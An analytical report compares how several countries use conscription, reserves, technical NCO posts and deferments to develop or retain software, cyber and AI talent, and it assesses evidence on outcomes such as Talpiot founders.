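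Zaqy (2026), in *Speech by Senior Minister of State for Defence, Mr Zaqy Mohamad*, insisted that national service is a civic duty and "not a transaction". The work-learn schemes reward talented conscripts with salaries and free tuition, but MINDEF reconciles them with this principle by treating them as full-time national service followed by regular service. The specialist does his duty like everyone else, and the salary pays for the time he has volunteered.

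### Civilian skills in the reserve

Most Singaporean engineers acquire their skills after full-time service, so the armed forces also look for engineers among reservists. Since 2022, reservists who have gained useful skills in their civilian jobs have been able to move to units that need those skills. Aslam Bin Mohamed Johan served as an army driver and later became a software engineer at the government's technology agency. In 2024 the armed forces moved him to a command that runs their digital systems.

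By February 2026 more than 850 reservists had made such a move, into over 20 fields including law and counselling as well as digital work. About 1,000 a year express interest or are put forward by their units, and Chan reported that about 20% get a transfer. He said the forces match skills to openings, but did not say which skills or openings were lacking.

Even if all 850 served the maximum of 40 days a year, they would provide only as much working time as about 93 people serving full-time, spread across every field. They contribute more through experience that a 20-year-old specialist cannot have. In 2026 the forces began assigning reservists with cyber expertise to teams that help protect telecommunications, power and transport networks. One of the first, Lye Han Wei, manages cyber threat intelligence at the government's media and communications regulator.

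Kenneth Tiong, an opposition member of parliament, thinks this still misses much of the country's talent. After hackers breached all four of Singapore's major telecoms companies, he called for a direct route into military cyber work for mid-career professionals, with lighter fitness requirements and better pay. Tiong (2026), in *Speech by Kenneth Tiong On MINDEF*, cites a British scheme that cut basic training from ten weeks to one month and put its first 30 recruits into operational posts by late 2025. He gives the example of a 40-year-old who tests networks for a living and is deterred by the current rules. The reserve scheme would not keep him for long either, because reserve duty ends at 40 for everyone except officers.

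## Technical posts within ordinary conscription

A technical conscript is a person who does ordinary compulsory service in a software, cyber or data post. Most of the armies discussed below keep recruits for about a year, so if they want programmers or network analysts, they mainly have to find recruits who already have the skills. Singapore's digital specialists serve for four years, which gives the armed forces time to train them.

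*Cyber Conscription* (Hurt and Sõmer, 2021) compares early schemes in Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. Hurt and Sõmer interviewed military and university staff in late 2019 and early 2020 for the International Centre for Defence and Security, a research institute in Tallinn. The six countries had no common definition of a cyber conscript, whose job could be anything from IT support to intelligence. They describe no post specifically for AI, and the closest are programming jobs in Estonia and Finland.

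### Recruits who already have the skills

All six countries had more volunteers than they needed. Sweden took 30 of 70 in 2020, Denmark took 16 of 80, and Switzerland chose its first class of 18 from 140 applicants.

Switzerland selects recruits a few weeks after basic training begins. Recruits can sit a 90-minute online exam in mathematics and computer science if they have good grades in IT, a high-school diploma and some knowledge of computing, or self-taught skills. The best 50 go on to a two-day assessment, which includes technical tests, an intelligence test and an extended security check, and the top 20 join the course. Finland also selects from recruits in basic training, testing their ability to read code and find anomalies in computer logs. It set no quota and took between two and 20 people a year, accepting that it would take a long time to fill all its reserve posts.

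In Estonia, very few conscripts in technical posts came straight from school. Most had a university degree or a couple of years of professional experience. The army was therefore mainly using skills they had already gained at university or work, whereas Israel's Talpiot trains its recruits from the age of 18. Schemes like Estonia's probably add little to a country's supply of AI specialists, however useful they are to the army.

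Technical posts also depend on the right people coming forward. Every year about 60,000 Norwegians who are about to turn 17 fill in a questionnaire for the armed forces, and in 2020 it had no questions about programming or technology. A Norwegian study that year concluded that the military was not yet very good at using conscription to find cyber talent. Estonia drew on a national education database that did not record professional certificates, so its Cyber Command relied on recommendations, word of mouth and applicants who contacted it. A gifted 18-year-old who had never heard of the Cyber Command could easily end up in the infantry. Adding a few questions to a form would cost little and help find more of these recruits.

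### Training or work

The schemes differed most in what conscripts did after basic training. The table shows the schemes as they were between 2019 and 2021. Denmark was then running a three-year trial, and Sweden and Switzerland planned to expand their schemes, so their numbers have probably changed since.

| Country | Cyber conscripts | Time in service | Main activity after basic training | Reserve role |
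|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 16 per intake, two intakes a year | 10 months | Courses, with two weeks on the job | No dedicated cyber reserve |
| Estonia | About 40 per intake, two intakes a year | 11 months | Programming, IT support, security | Reserve posts with short refresher courses |
| Finland | 2 to 20 a year | Up to 11.5 months | Network monitoring, coding, system design | Wartime posts in senior headquarters |
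| Norway | Not stated | 12 or 16 months | Assisting in operations rooms | A dedicated unit proposed |
| Sweden | 30 in 2020; 60 planned for 2022 | 38 weeks of training | Courses, then six weeks in a future unit | Wartime posts for all |
| Switzerland | About 20 per course, two courses a year | 440 days in total | Courses, then support for specialist teams | Yearly refresher courses |

Denmark used the scheme to recruit professionals, so it could spend nearly all the time on teaching. More than half of its 2020 intake took military jobs afterwards. Sweden wanted trained people for its intelligence agencies, rescue services and defence industry as well as its army. The KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm taught the conscripts for much of a 22-week specialist block, which earned them about 30 university credits. Estonia put its conscripts to work with much less teaching.

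A posting to a technical command does not guarantee technical work. Conscripts made up 11% of Norway's cyber defence force and served mostly in communications and guard duty.

Hurt and Sõmer warned that conscripts who work much more than they learn may feel like free labour. Estonia's scheme seems the most exposed to this complaint, because an experienced programmer could do similar work for a salary. Some countries offer a qualification in return. Swiss conscripts can take a three-day exam for a federal certificate in cybersecurity, and Finns receive proof of their service to show employers. The armed forces also take a risk, since some conscripts see classified systems and then leave with what they know.

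Sõmer later argued in an article for Centrum Balticum that armies should also admit people without an IT background who could explain technical choices and risks to commanders. They might suit a short term of service well, because they would need less time to learn the army's software.

### Estonia from 2025 to 2027

Estonia has since changed both the length of service and the number of conscripts. According to Militarnyi's *Duration of Conscript Service to Be Increased in Estonia*, as of April 2025 men who started in January or July served 11 months, and those who started in October served eight.

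The armed forces then cut the 2026 call-up from the usual 4,000 or so to 1,200 to give their regular staff time for their own training. They gave priority to applicants who wanted a military career, as ERR News' *Conscript callup drops significantly for a year in 2026* reported. That presumably counted against programmers who intended to return to civilian jobs.

Numbers are due to recover in 2027, when every conscript will serve 12 months. Estonian World's *Estonia to introduce a universal 12-month military service* gives a planned intake of 4,100, of whom 344, or about 8%, will go to the Cyber Command. That is more than four times the roughly 80 a year whom Hurt and Sõmer counted. But the command also includes a headquarters and communications battalion and a strategic communications centre, and Estonia formally calls everyone who serves in the command a cyber conscript. The number in programming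 and security posts is probably much smaller.

Lieutenant General Andrus Merilo, commander of the Estonian forces, cited the complexity of modern equipment as a reason for longer service. He said that six months of training only lays a foundation and that proficiency takes longer, according to Estonian World's *Estonia to extend conscript service to 12 months from 2027*.

Estonia has also tried to save time by counting service towards a qualification. In late 2020 the defence forces agreed with a vocational college, Kehtna, that its IT students could do their internship as cyber conscripts. Education Estonia's *IT students have an opportunity to pass military service* describes the resulting pilot and notes that combining school and service takes less time than completing them separately. Singapore's polytechnic scheme works on the same principle, but with a much longer term.

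### How much work a short term leaves

The Estonian Ministry of Defence's *Cyber security* describes how a cyber conscript spends his 11 months. He does ten weeks of basic infantry training, an 11-week course in cyber skills and an 18-week internship. These take up 39 of the roughly 48 weeks, and the remaining nine presumably go to leave, exercises and other duties.

The same method gives a rough estimate for other terms:

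useful weeks = length of term − basic training − job training − time spent waiting for clearance

Swedish vetting takes eight weeks. It causes no delay if it runs alongside basic training, but a recruit loses all eight weeks if it starts only when he reaches his unit and he cannot use the systems until it ends. The table assumes ten weeks of basic training and compares Estonia's 11-week course with one as long as Sweden's 22-week specialist block.

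| Term | Total weeks | 11-week course, no wait | 11-week course, 8-week wait | 22-week course, no wait | 22-week course, 8-week wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 35 | 14 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 12 months | 52 | 31 | 23 | 20 | 12 |
| 18 months | 78 | 57 | 49 | 46 | 38 |

These figures overstate working time because they do not subtract leave or exercises. If conscripts elsewhere lose time at Estonia's rate, the best case falls to about seven weeks of work in an eight-month term, 21 in a 12-month term and 42 in an 18-month term.

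In seven weeks, a conscript could label some data for a machine-learning model or repair an existing program. In 21 weeks, he might build a modest tool, but somebody else would have to maintain it after he left. Only the 18-month term is long enough for him to collect data, train a model, see how it fails in use and improve it.

Training takes the same time whatever the term, so lengthening service increases useful work by a larger percentage than it increases the term. Going from 12 months to 18 lengthens service by 50% but increases useful work by more than 80%, from 31 weeks to 57. Estonia's extra month could add about a quarter to the 18-week internship if the Cyber Command spends all of it on work.

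The calculation also shows why armies prefer people who need little teaching. A recruit who can skip the course has 42 weeks left in a 12-month term, before subtracting leave. He still has to learn the army's own systems, and a degree in machine learning won't help him much with those.

Switzerland gets around the limit by spreading service over several years. Its cyber conscripts first train for 40 weeks, including an eight-to-ten-week internship with an outside body such as the police or a telecoms company. They serve most of the remaining 160 days in yearly refresher courses of about three weeks, so they take about eight years to finish. Most go to university in between and return with better skills. But three weeks a year is too little to run a project, so they support professional teams.

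Finland relies on its reserve for experience as well. It hand-picks cyber reservists, who each need recommendations from two people. It lets them work on live classified systems more than it lets conscripts. Estonian refresher courses are too short to teach advanced skills, but keen reservists can join the cyber unit of the Defence League, a volunteer force that trains regularly.

### Mass digital training in South Korea

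South Korea's 18-month army term gives technical conscripts more time than they would have in most of these countries. In July 2022, the government set out to teach digital skills to soldiers on a large scale.

Lim's *Ministry of Science and ICT and Ministry of National Defense to Train* reports that the science and defence ministries aimed to train 50,000 people by 2026 to work in the digital industry after discharge. Soldiers would take online courses in AI and software. Pilot units would get café-style study rooms, and each would partner with a technology company whose staff would mentor soldiers and host visits. The ministries also wanted 1,000 military specialists, and sent officers to the AI graduate schools of Sungkyunkwan and Chung-Ang universities.

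It is unclear whether the ministries reached either target. The larger one is about 11,000 people a year, or one for every 20 South Korean men who turn 20, which seems achievable if finishing an online course counts. But the ministries had promised people who would work in the industry. To check that, they would need to track soldiers into their civilian jobs and find out how many would have worked in the industry anyway. A computer science student who takes an AI course in his barracks and then joins Naver would count as a success, even if the course taught him nothing new.

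The current mass programme, named for 500,000 "drone warriors", aims to teach every member of the forces basic drone handling, just as everyone learns to use a rifle (송, 2026, *병역자원 33만→12만…드론·로봇·AI로 바뀌는 전장*). The 2026 budget is 33 billion won, about 66,000 won for each of the 500,000, and the army plans to issue 11,265 commercial drones for training. The programme may well make the forces better at using drones, but it will produce few people who can write the software that flies them.

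### Science and technology officers

South Korea also tried to copy Talpiot on a small scale. From 2014 the defence ministry selected second- and third-year students at four science universities, including KAIST, and later posted them to the Agency for Defense Development, the state's weapons laboratory, to do research for three years. As of 2021, 79 people had come through the programme, of whom 38 had left after the compulsory period and 41 were still at the agency, according to Yang in *‘Defense Science’ Experts Now Trained at the Military Academy*.

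Just over half stayed, but retention among officers who had a choice may have been close to zero. A student selected in 2014 would have graduated around 2016 or 2017 and finished the compulsory three years of service around 2019 or 2020, so only about the first two classes could have left by 2021. If the classes were of similar size, many of the 41 were probably still serving their compulsory term.

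The ministry decided that it had chosen the wrong people, so it planned to send second-year cadets from the military academies to study at KAIST, then assign them to the same agency to work in newer fields such as AI, quantum technology and cyber operations. Cadets have already chosen a long military career, so they are more likely to stay.

This shrinks the talent pool, because the ministry would now choose future researchers from a few classes of officer cadets instead of from the students of four leading science universities. Early departures are a failure only from the military's point of view. A 26-year-old who leaves the weapons laboratory for a doctorate or a private AI company takes three years of research experience with him, and if he stays in the country, it still benefits.

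South Korea copied Talpiot's selection of gifted students but required only half as many years of service after the degree. Its program also had to compete with three-year research jobs in civilian laboratories, which were open to the same students.

### The plan for skilled non-commissioned officers

To address short service terms, the defence ministry has proposed a longer term that men can choose. They would serve as non-commissioned officers (NCOs), who rank between ordinary soldiers and commissioned officers. The "technology-intensive" NCO posts, proposed in June 2026, would cover AI, cyber operations and systems in which people and unmanned vehicles work together, according to Herald Business' *Service terms of four to five years under review*.

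The plan has changed over time. In April the defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, spoke of letting conscripts move into technical NCO posts during their service (The Korea Times, *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage*, 2026). President Lee Jae-myung's proposal offered ten months as a conscript or 36 as an NCO (Yi, *What Lee Jae Myung's selective enlistment plan means for Korea's shrinking military*, 2026). By August the options were 18 to 21 months or four to five years (The Korea Times, 2026). The presidential office expects the system to begin in 2027 and promised a detailed plan by the end of 2026 (Asia Economy, *Blue House*).

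The longer term makes sense for a technical job. Suppose a post needs a full year of training after ten weeks of basic training. Before subtracting leave, an 18-month conscript would have 16 weeks left for work, and a four-year NCO would have 146. The NCO would do about nine times as much skilled work in less than three times the service. Ahn's version would also let commanders watch a conscript at work before offering him the longer post.

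The president's ten-month option would have had the opposite effect on men who stayed conscripts. If they took Estonia's course, they would have only 22 weeks left for useful work, down from 57, so the army would have had little reason to give them technical posts. The defence ministry says it is not considering a shorter term. *They say the selective volunteer system is not a 'volunteer military'* (Kim and Kang, 2026) reports two of the ministry's reasons, that troop numbers might fall too low and that fewer men would choose four or five years as an NCO if the alternative were only 12 months.

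### Who would sign up

The army already struggles to find NCOs. It filled 95% of its NCO vacancies in 2020 but only 42% in 2024. In 2025, 4,917 NCOs left and 1,470 joined. Kim and Kang cite poor treatment and remote postings as reasons. They put a new sergeant's average monthly pay at about 2.8 million won, rising to around 3 million in 2027.

The ministry wants about 50,000 skilled NCOs. If all of them were in post at once and each served four to five years, it would have to recruit 10,000 to 12,500 a year. Even the lower figure is nearly seven times the number of NCOs who joined the army in 2025. The navy and air force would recruit some, existing NCOs could retrain and others would extend their service, so the real requirement should be lower. But the ministry would still have to improve recruitment dramatically while the number of young men falls.

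The Korea Times' *6 in 10 Koreans back mandatory military service for women* (2026) reports that nearly half of respondents to a Reform Institute survey backed the choice between the two terms, but people in their twenties and thirties strongly opposed it. Lee Il-woo of the Korea Defense Network told Yi that many would rather start a civilian career sooner than live on a junior NCO's pay with little personal freedom.

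AI specialists have particularly good alternatives to the NCO post. A man with a master's degree in machine learning can seek a civilian research place, whereas the NCO post would keep him in uniform and last at least a year longer. The NCO post will probably appeal more to graduates of technical high schools and to students who cannot get a research place. These recruits may be well suited to operating and maintaining AI systems but would seldom design new ones.

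The ministry intends to attract NCOs with training in their speciality and help finding a job afterwards. Some in the military worry that too much of this training would distract NCOs from their duties. But cutting it back would weaken the main reason for a technically minded 20-year-old to serve four years.

Critics also dispute who would benefit. Yoo Seung-min, a former member of parliament, argues that poverty would force some men into the longer term. Jeong Han-beom, a professor at the Korea National Defense University, replies that the state would be offering them a chance to learn advanced technology and build a career. Seo Bok-kyung, a political scientist, worries that if recruiters prefer applicants who have studied IT, high-school graduates without that background, who may need the training most, will struggle to get the posts.

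Both sides are still arguing about a plan. The first men to take these posts, in 2027, would leave in 2031 or 2032, and no one can see until then whether the experience helps them find work in AI.

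## Deferments and exemptions for technical workers

South Korea's proposed NCO posts would keep a technician in uniform for four or five years, but a state can also leave him in his civilian job. Russia does this for young staff of approved technology companies. Ukraine, under Russian invasion since 2022, does it for about 1.4 million workers of all kinds. Iran lets some top graduates complete their service through research projects.

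In Russia and Ukraine, a man is protected from military service only while he works for a company the government has approved. South Korea's designated institutions also need approval, but their researchers serve a fixed term under service rules, whereas a deferred Russian programmer is an ordinary employee.

| | Russia | Ukraine | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Male graduates aged 18 to 30 at accredited IT companies | Workers liable for mobilisation at employers with "critical" status | Distinguished graduates with a research project |
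| Who approves | Digital ministry accredits the company | A ministry responsible for the sector grants the status | National Elites Foundation runs the scheme |
| How long it lasts | Up to age 30, if he keeps meeting the conditions | A limited period, while the employer keeps its status | Unclear |
| What ends it | Leaving the job, or the company's loss of accreditation | Leaving the job, the employer's loss of status, or a cut to get under the limit | Unclear |
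| People covered | No separate count for IT | About 1.4 million in September 2026 | Unclear |

### Russia's accredited technology companies

The Russian deferment dates from a presidential decree of 2 March 2022, which was meant to speed up the growth of the IT industry. *The acceptance of applications for deferred service of IT specialists* (2024), from Tatarstan's Ministry of Digital Development, lists the conditions. An applicant must be a Russian citizen, have a degree in a subject on an official list, work normal hours under an employment contract, and have worked for a minimum period at accredited companies. Freelancers and self-taught programmers therefore do not qualify, regardless of skill.

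In 2024, a technical worker who wanted to avoid the autumn draft applied through the state services website by 6 August. His employer checked the details and sent them to the digital ministry by 11 August. The employer could also put him on the list itself.

That timetable suited two drafts a year. Since January 2026 Russian draft boards have met all year round, although recruits still leave for their units only from April to mid-July and from October to December, according to *Changes in Military Registration Rules in 2026* (2026). In August Garant.ru (2026), a legal news service, reported that IT specialists no longer had to file a separate summer application. Colonel General Yevgeny Burdinsky of the General Staff said that employers and state bodies now supply the data and the military register updates deferments automatically. *Более 350 тыс. россиян получили отсрочку от призыва без визита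 в военкомат* (Алешин, 2026) cites Burdinsky's figure of more than 350,000 people who had obtained a deferment or exemption without visiting a recruitment office. That figure includes students and fathers of two or more children, so it is a poor measure of how many programmers the scheme protects.

A man who meets the conditions at 23 and keeps a qualifying job until he passes the draft age at 30 never serves. He has less freedom to change jobs for seven years but avoids one year in the army. The deferment carries no other obligations and is the same whether he trains language models or spends the whole time maintaining an online shop.

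Accreditation stops companies from simply calling themselves IT firms to shield their staff from the draft, but it also exposes employees to their employer's mistakes. In June 2026 the digital ministry warned that nearly 3,000 companies would lose their accreditation unless they applied to confirm it by 1 July, a deadline it had already extended. More than 16,000 had applied by then, so roughly one company in six was at risk. CNews's *Власти предупреждают* (2026) pointed out that staff would suffer first, because men under 30 would face the draft and employees would lose access to subsidised mortgages. The companies would lose tax breaks.

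The government has also made accreditation harder to get. From January 2026 it tightened its control over companies' shareholders, finances and openness, and made spending on education a condition, according to Acsour's *Drastic Overhaul of IT Company Accreditation Rules*. The consultancy Delret explained in *Правила ИТ-аккредитации изменятся* (2025) that companies under foreign control cannot be accredited and that the position of some others with foreign shareholders was uncertain. In April 2026 Delret's legal digest reported that companies might also lose accreditation for carrying traffic from VPNs, which people use to reach blocked websites.

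A 25-year-old programmer's military status can now depend on who owns shares in his company or how it treats internet traffic. These criteria have little to do with whether he would be more useful at work or in the army. They presumably give the government a good deal of leverage, since a company that resists could lose its tax breaks and have its young male employees drafted.

Russia also has military science companies, in which conscripts do research in uniform. These belong with technical units, not deferments, and too little is established about their current entry rules and size to include them here.

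### Research projects in Iran, and the Turkish case

Iran's National Elites Foundation, a state body that supports gifted people, opened registration for its "specialised military service" on 21 June 2026. Lorestan University's *National Elites Foundation Call for Registration in the Shahid Sayyad Shirazi Plan* (2026) describes the scheme as an alternative pathway for distinguished graduates of Iranian and foreign universities. They complete their service by carrying out research and innovation projects for government bodies.

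The Iranian plan is closer to alternative service than to a deferment, because the man fulfils his service obligation. Unlike the South Korean and Taiwanese schemes, it centres on a project that some part of the government wants. South Korea, for example, requires 36 months of research regardless of the results. The foundation published a question-and-answer booklet about the plan in the winter of 2020–21, but the current grades, age limits and project lengths are unclear.

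There is a defence version too. A man applies on a form from Ferdowsi University of Mashhad, giving his grades, education and training. If his field and skills match current needs, the university's centre telephones him and passes his application to the defence industry, which may call him to interview. The centre has full discretion over whom it puts forward. A student therefore needs both good marks and an available project that matches his subject.

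Iran also offers a military-service concession to people working in "knowledge-based" firms, a legal category for technology companies. Shiraz University of Medical Sciences lists it among the forms of state support for these firms, along with help with exports and leasing. The concession's current terms are unclear, so it cannot be compared with Russia's.

Turkey cannot be included in the comparison because it is not established which research staff now qualify for deferment, or for how long. Its defence ministry issued a regulation on postponing call-up (Millî Savunma Bakanlığı, 2009), but it is unclear whether that regulation still applies. Law 7179 is the present basis for deferments, according to *2026 Yılı Yoklama İşlemlerine İlişkin Duyuru*, a consular notice from T.C. Tebriz Başkonsolosluğu.

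### Reserved workers in Ukraine

Ukraine's scheme applies to wartime mobilisation, which covers men aged 25 to 60. An employer with "critical" status can "reserve" some of its staff, who then stay in their jobs instead of being mobilised.

A company must first obtain the status from the ministry responsible for its sector. The defence ministry, for instance, reviews arms makers. Universities and research institutes apply to the education ministry, which decides by formal order, according to the ministry's chart (МОН України, 2026). A separate law, in force since December 2025, provides for temporary reservation of workers at defence firms, according to EY's *Changes in the regulation of reservation of employees liable for military service* (2025).

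LCF Law Group's *Higher Salaries, Tighter Limits, Status Reviews* explains the new conditions that Ukraine's government set on 30 May 2026 for reserving employees from military service. Average pay at the company must now be at least three times the minimum wage, or 25,941 hryvnias a month, up from 21,618. Employers in areas near the fighting keep the lower figure. A company may generally reserve at most half of its employees who are liable for service.

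Technology firms have their own route to critical status through Diia City, a special legal regime for the industry. Membership alone used to satisfy one of the criteria. Now a member must also pay its employees and contractors an average of at least €1,200 a month (about 61,000 hryvnias at mid-2026 exchange rates), more than twice the general threshold. An established software exporter can probably meet that requirement easily, but a start-up that pays partly in shares may not, even if its engineers are better.

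The number of people with reservations rose from about 1.0 million to 1.3 million in 2025, and dev.ua's *The Minister of Economy revealed how much the number of reserved specialists* adds an industry estimate that 18,000 to 20,000 of them were IT specialists, about 1.5% of the total. So the scheme mainly covers workers in manufacturing, transport and energy. In September 2026 manufacturing had around 20% of the reserved workers and transport 12%, according to Finance.ua's *Стало відомо, скільки українців заброньовано від мобілізації* (2026).

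Most men in Ukrainian IT have no reservation. The website DOU surveyed more than 7,800 of them living in the country, and Komersant Ukrainian's *Only 13% of men in IT have reservations* (2025) reported the results:

| Position | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Reserved by main employer | 13% |
| Reserved through a second job | 4% |
| Deferred on other grounds | 15% |
| Not subject to mobilisation | 24% |
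| No reservation or other protection | 44% |

The last group and the two reserved groups together make up the 61% of respondents who needed a reservation to stay out of the army, and only 28% of those who needed one had it. Respondents may not be typical, but the sample is large and the gap is wide.

The cap also gives managers the unusual power to choose which employees to protect from service. A Ukrainian company with 40 programmers liable for service, for example, can protect only 20. Its managers may choose the people who are hardest to replace, or the ones they get on with. South Korea's doctoral track, by contrast, ranks applicants by published rules, though its scoring has faults.

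### Abuse of protected jobs

Russia is also at war, but its IT deferment applies to the ordinary draft, not to mobilisation. It mostly spares a young programmer a year of lost pay and unpleasant conditions. A Ukrainian who loses his reservation may be sent to the front, so he has far more reason than a Russian programmer to keep a protected job, accept worse treatment in it, or pay for a fake one.

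Oksana Ferchuk, Ukraine's minister of digital transformation, told DOU in August 2026 that some IT companies abuse the system by reserving a number of workers and then failing to revise it after cutting staff (Герцева, 2026, *Бронювання "айтівців" візьмуть під контроль*). In her example, a company has 100 liable employees and 50 reservations. If it dismisses 40 men who had no reservation, its limit falls to 30, and it is protecting 20 people too many. Some companies may do this on purpose and others may just be slow with their paperwork, but Ferchuk's example doesn't distinguish between the two. She warned that any abuse puts the whole system in doubt.

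Under the May rules, a company that exceeds the limit can lose its critical status, and it has ten working days to cancel the extra reservations through the government's online portal. The previous rules set no direct penalty.

Part-time work offered another way around the cap. A company with 20 liable men could reserve ten. If it hired 20 more part-time who already worked elsewhere, it could reserve 20, while their other employers still counted them towards their own limits. Since 1 September 2026 each part-timer has counted at only one workplace. Nearly a quarter of the reservations in the DOU survey came through a second job, which suggests that some men look for a second employer because the first cannot reserve them. The figure is not evidence of fraud, since many programmers have two jobs.

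The obvious danger is sham employment, where the job exists only on paper, though how common it is in IT is unknown. The pay threshold should deter some of it, because an employer owes tax on every wage it declares, but a man who fears the front might be willing to repay the company for the tax. 112.ua's *Ukraine Overhauls Mobilization and Exemption Rules, Taking Effect in April 2026* reports that from that month the authorities were also to check critical companies regularly against tax and pension records. Such checks can expose a worker who does not appear on the payroll, but they are much less useful for detecting one who draws a declared salary and does no work.

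The economy minister, Oleksandr Kravchenko, credits the pay rule with raising average wages at critical companies from 14,200 to 26,000 hryvnias in two years and bringing more than 157 billion hryvnias into the budget. The new average is only 59 hryvnias above the general threshold, so many companies may be declaring just enough to qualify. Some of the increase is probably money they used to pay in cash. The higher declared wages still help the treasury, but they do not show that workers are better off by the same amount or that the protected jobs are the most valuable.

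The government's most sweeping check required companies to prove their status again. Existing decisions expired no later than 1 September 2026, and SUD.UA's *Employee Reservations Under Threat* (2026) warned that thousands of employers might fail. About 15% of companies lost their status over the summer. *Кожне сьоме підприємство ОПК не підтвердило статус критично важливого* (Крижний, 2026) reported that 14% of defence firms did not confirm theirs, even though the defence ministry had simplified the procedure for the main arms producers. Defence firms that failed the review can still reapply under the general procedure, so failing does not prove that a company had cheated.

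The number of reserved workers soon recovered to about 1.4 million. Newly approved companies may account for part of the recovery. Before the review, 9,000 companies gained critical status in the year when reservations rose by 300,000, according to УНН's *За останній рік кількість заброньованих зросла на 300 000 осіб*. Some workers may also have moved to employers that still had critical status.

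The armed forces have asked for fewer reservations. Kravchenko replies that removing a company's status adds few soldiers, and his ministry says that only a small share of the workers who lost their reservations in earlier rounds reached the army. His job is to keep the economy running, which gives him a reason to say this, and he did not explain where the others went. If he is right, a stricter review mostly moves men into other protected jobs, other deferments or hiding, and an IT company that fails it could lose its engineers without the army gaining them.

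## Effects on skills, research output and new companies

A scheme for talented conscripts can have impressive graduates and still add little, because many of them would have done well anyway. About 3% of the graduates of Talpiot, Israel's science degree and military research programme, have founded a company worth more than $1 billion, compared with 0.6% of people with an MBA from Stanford University. Globes published these figures in April 2026, from a study by Omer Doron and Ilya Strebulaev. They are the most striking evidence for early selection, but they don't show how many of those companies would exist without Talpiot.

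### What the founder study compares

Doron and Strebulaev, a professor at Stanford's business school, used data on about 50 years of Talpiot graduates, covering nearly the programme's entire history. Doron is a graduate himself, which may have helped him trace people whose early work was secret but also gives him a stake in the programme's reputation.

About a quarter of Talpiot graduates became entrepreneurs, and one in eight of those entrepreneurs, or about 3% of all graduates, founded a billion-dollar company. Talpiot graduates founded about 10% of Israel's billion-dollar companies and about 30% of those worth more than $10 billion. The 3% appears to count people rather than companies, so it would include each co-founder of the same company separately. Three of the four founders of Wiz, the cybersecurity company that Google bought for $32 billion, went through Talpiot. If the programme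 has 1,400 to 2,000 graduates, 3% is 42 to 60 people, and the three Wiz founders make up 5 to 7% of them.

Stanford's business graduates start companies more often than Talpiot's. *Quantifying Stanford GSB's Founder Effect* (Gilbert, 2025) reports that 38% of the school's alumni from the past three decades have founded one. Dividing the 0.6% of alumni who founded a billion-dollar company by this 38% suggests that about one in 60 Stanford founders did so, compared with one in eight at Talpiot. This estimate is rough because the two Stanford figures come from different counts. Still, the gap in billion-dollar companies seems to come from how much the companies grew, since Talpiot graduates were less likely to start one.

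The type of company could explain much of this. About 70% of the Stanford companies are in five sectors, which include finance, consumer products and professional services as well as technology. A consultancy can succeed without being worth a billion dollars. Talpiot graduates who start companies have a background in science and military research, which gives them good reason to go into technology. Stanford graduates in computer science or electrical engineering would be a fairer comparison.

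Doron and Strebulaev also found that about 9% of Talpiot graduates are professors at leading universities in Israel and abroad. Half of those who completed a doctorate became professors, which implies that about 18% of graduates have a doctorate. People can therefore serve until 27 and still have a career in research. But Talpiot selects teenagers for exceptional ability in physics, so many would probably have become professors whatever the army did with them afterwards.

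Strebulaev himself has warned against this kind of inference. He found that nearly a fifth of the founders of American billion-dollar companies had attended Stanford, but told Stanford GSB (2021) that this meant little by itself, because many founders of ordinary venture-backed companies had gone there too.

His later work deals with part of the problem. Strebulaev (2026), in *The Best US Universities for Unicorn Founders*, compares the founders of billion-dollar companies with a random sample of founders who first raised venture capital in the same years. For each university he calculates

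ratio = share of billion-dollar founders who went there ÷ share of comparison founders who went there

A ratio above 1 means the university has more billion-dollar founders than its share of venture-backed founders would suggest. The same analysis for former employers covers 1,751 American companies and more than 4,300 founders. The Israeli army was among the employers with significantly more billion-dollar founders than expected, according to CTech's *Israel's universities produce unicorn founders at one of the highest rates*.

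So founders from the Israeli army do well even among founders who already have investor backing. But the comparison matches founders only by year, not by ability. OpenAI had the highest ratio of any employer, at nearly 15, and it hires people who are already among the best in their field. The army's ratio may also be high because it selects able people.

### Separating the programme from the people

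The gap between Talpiot and Stanford graduates has two parts:

observed gap = effect of the programme + gap that would have existed anyway

The second part is the selection effect, a difference in results that comes from who was admitted rather than from what the programme did. Stefanos Zenios, a Stanford professor, draws the same distinction for his own school's founders and told Gilbert that he believes both parts matter. Both probably matter for Talpiot too, but a government would need to know the size of each before copying the programme.

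The table divides the gap of 2.4 percentage points under different assumptions about what Talpiot's recruits would have done without it.

| Share who would have founded a billion-dollar company anyway | Effect of Talpiot | Selection effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | +2.4 points | 0 |
| 2% | +1 point | +1.4 points |
| 3% | 0 | +2.4 points |
| 4% | −1 point | +3.4 points |

The last row is possible because Talpiot takes nine years, and some recruits might otherwise have started a company in that time. The published figures fit every row equally well.

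A better test compares applicants just above the cut-off for admission with those just below it. Applicants one point apart on an entrance test have almost the same ability on average, so if those admitted do much better later, the programme is the likely reason. *The Making of a Manager* (Grönqvist and Lindqvist, 2015) uses this method to study officer training among Swedish conscripts, and shows what a similar study of technical talent would involve.

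Sweden gave each man four ability tests and added up the results, for a total between 4 and 36. The army then converted the total to a final score from 1 to 9, and a man needed at least a 6 to train as a platoon officer. In the 1980s, the lowest total that converted to a 6 was 22. At that cutoff, the share of men who trained as platoon officers jumped from about 1% to about 11%. The conversion was a military secret, so nobody could aim to score just high enough to qualify.

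Most men above the line still did not become platoon officers, so Grönqvist and Lindqvist had to scale up the difference between the two groups. Suppose the share of men who later became managers was 0.5 percentage points higher just above the line than just below it. If the extra 10% who trained as officers account for all of that difference, the training raised their chances of becoming managers by 0.5 ÷ 0.10 = 5 percentage points.

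Grönqvist and Lindqvist studied 665,150 men who took the tests between 1970 and 1988. Among ordinary soldiers comparable to those trained as platoon officers, 6.7% were civilian managers between the ages of 30 and 40. Platoon officer training raised that share by about 75%, or about five percentage points. It had no clear effect on pay, and it delayed the start of civilian work by about a year, partly because more of the men who received it went on to higher degrees.

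Training as a platoon officer, who led about 20 soldiers, improved Swedish men's chances of becoming managers, but training to lead a squad of seven or eight did not. This fits the claim by veterans of Israel's Unit 81 that early responsibility shaped their careers. But the Swedish men were of somewhat above-average ability and learned to lead soldiers, so the result may not hold for exceptional physicists who learn to build radar systems.

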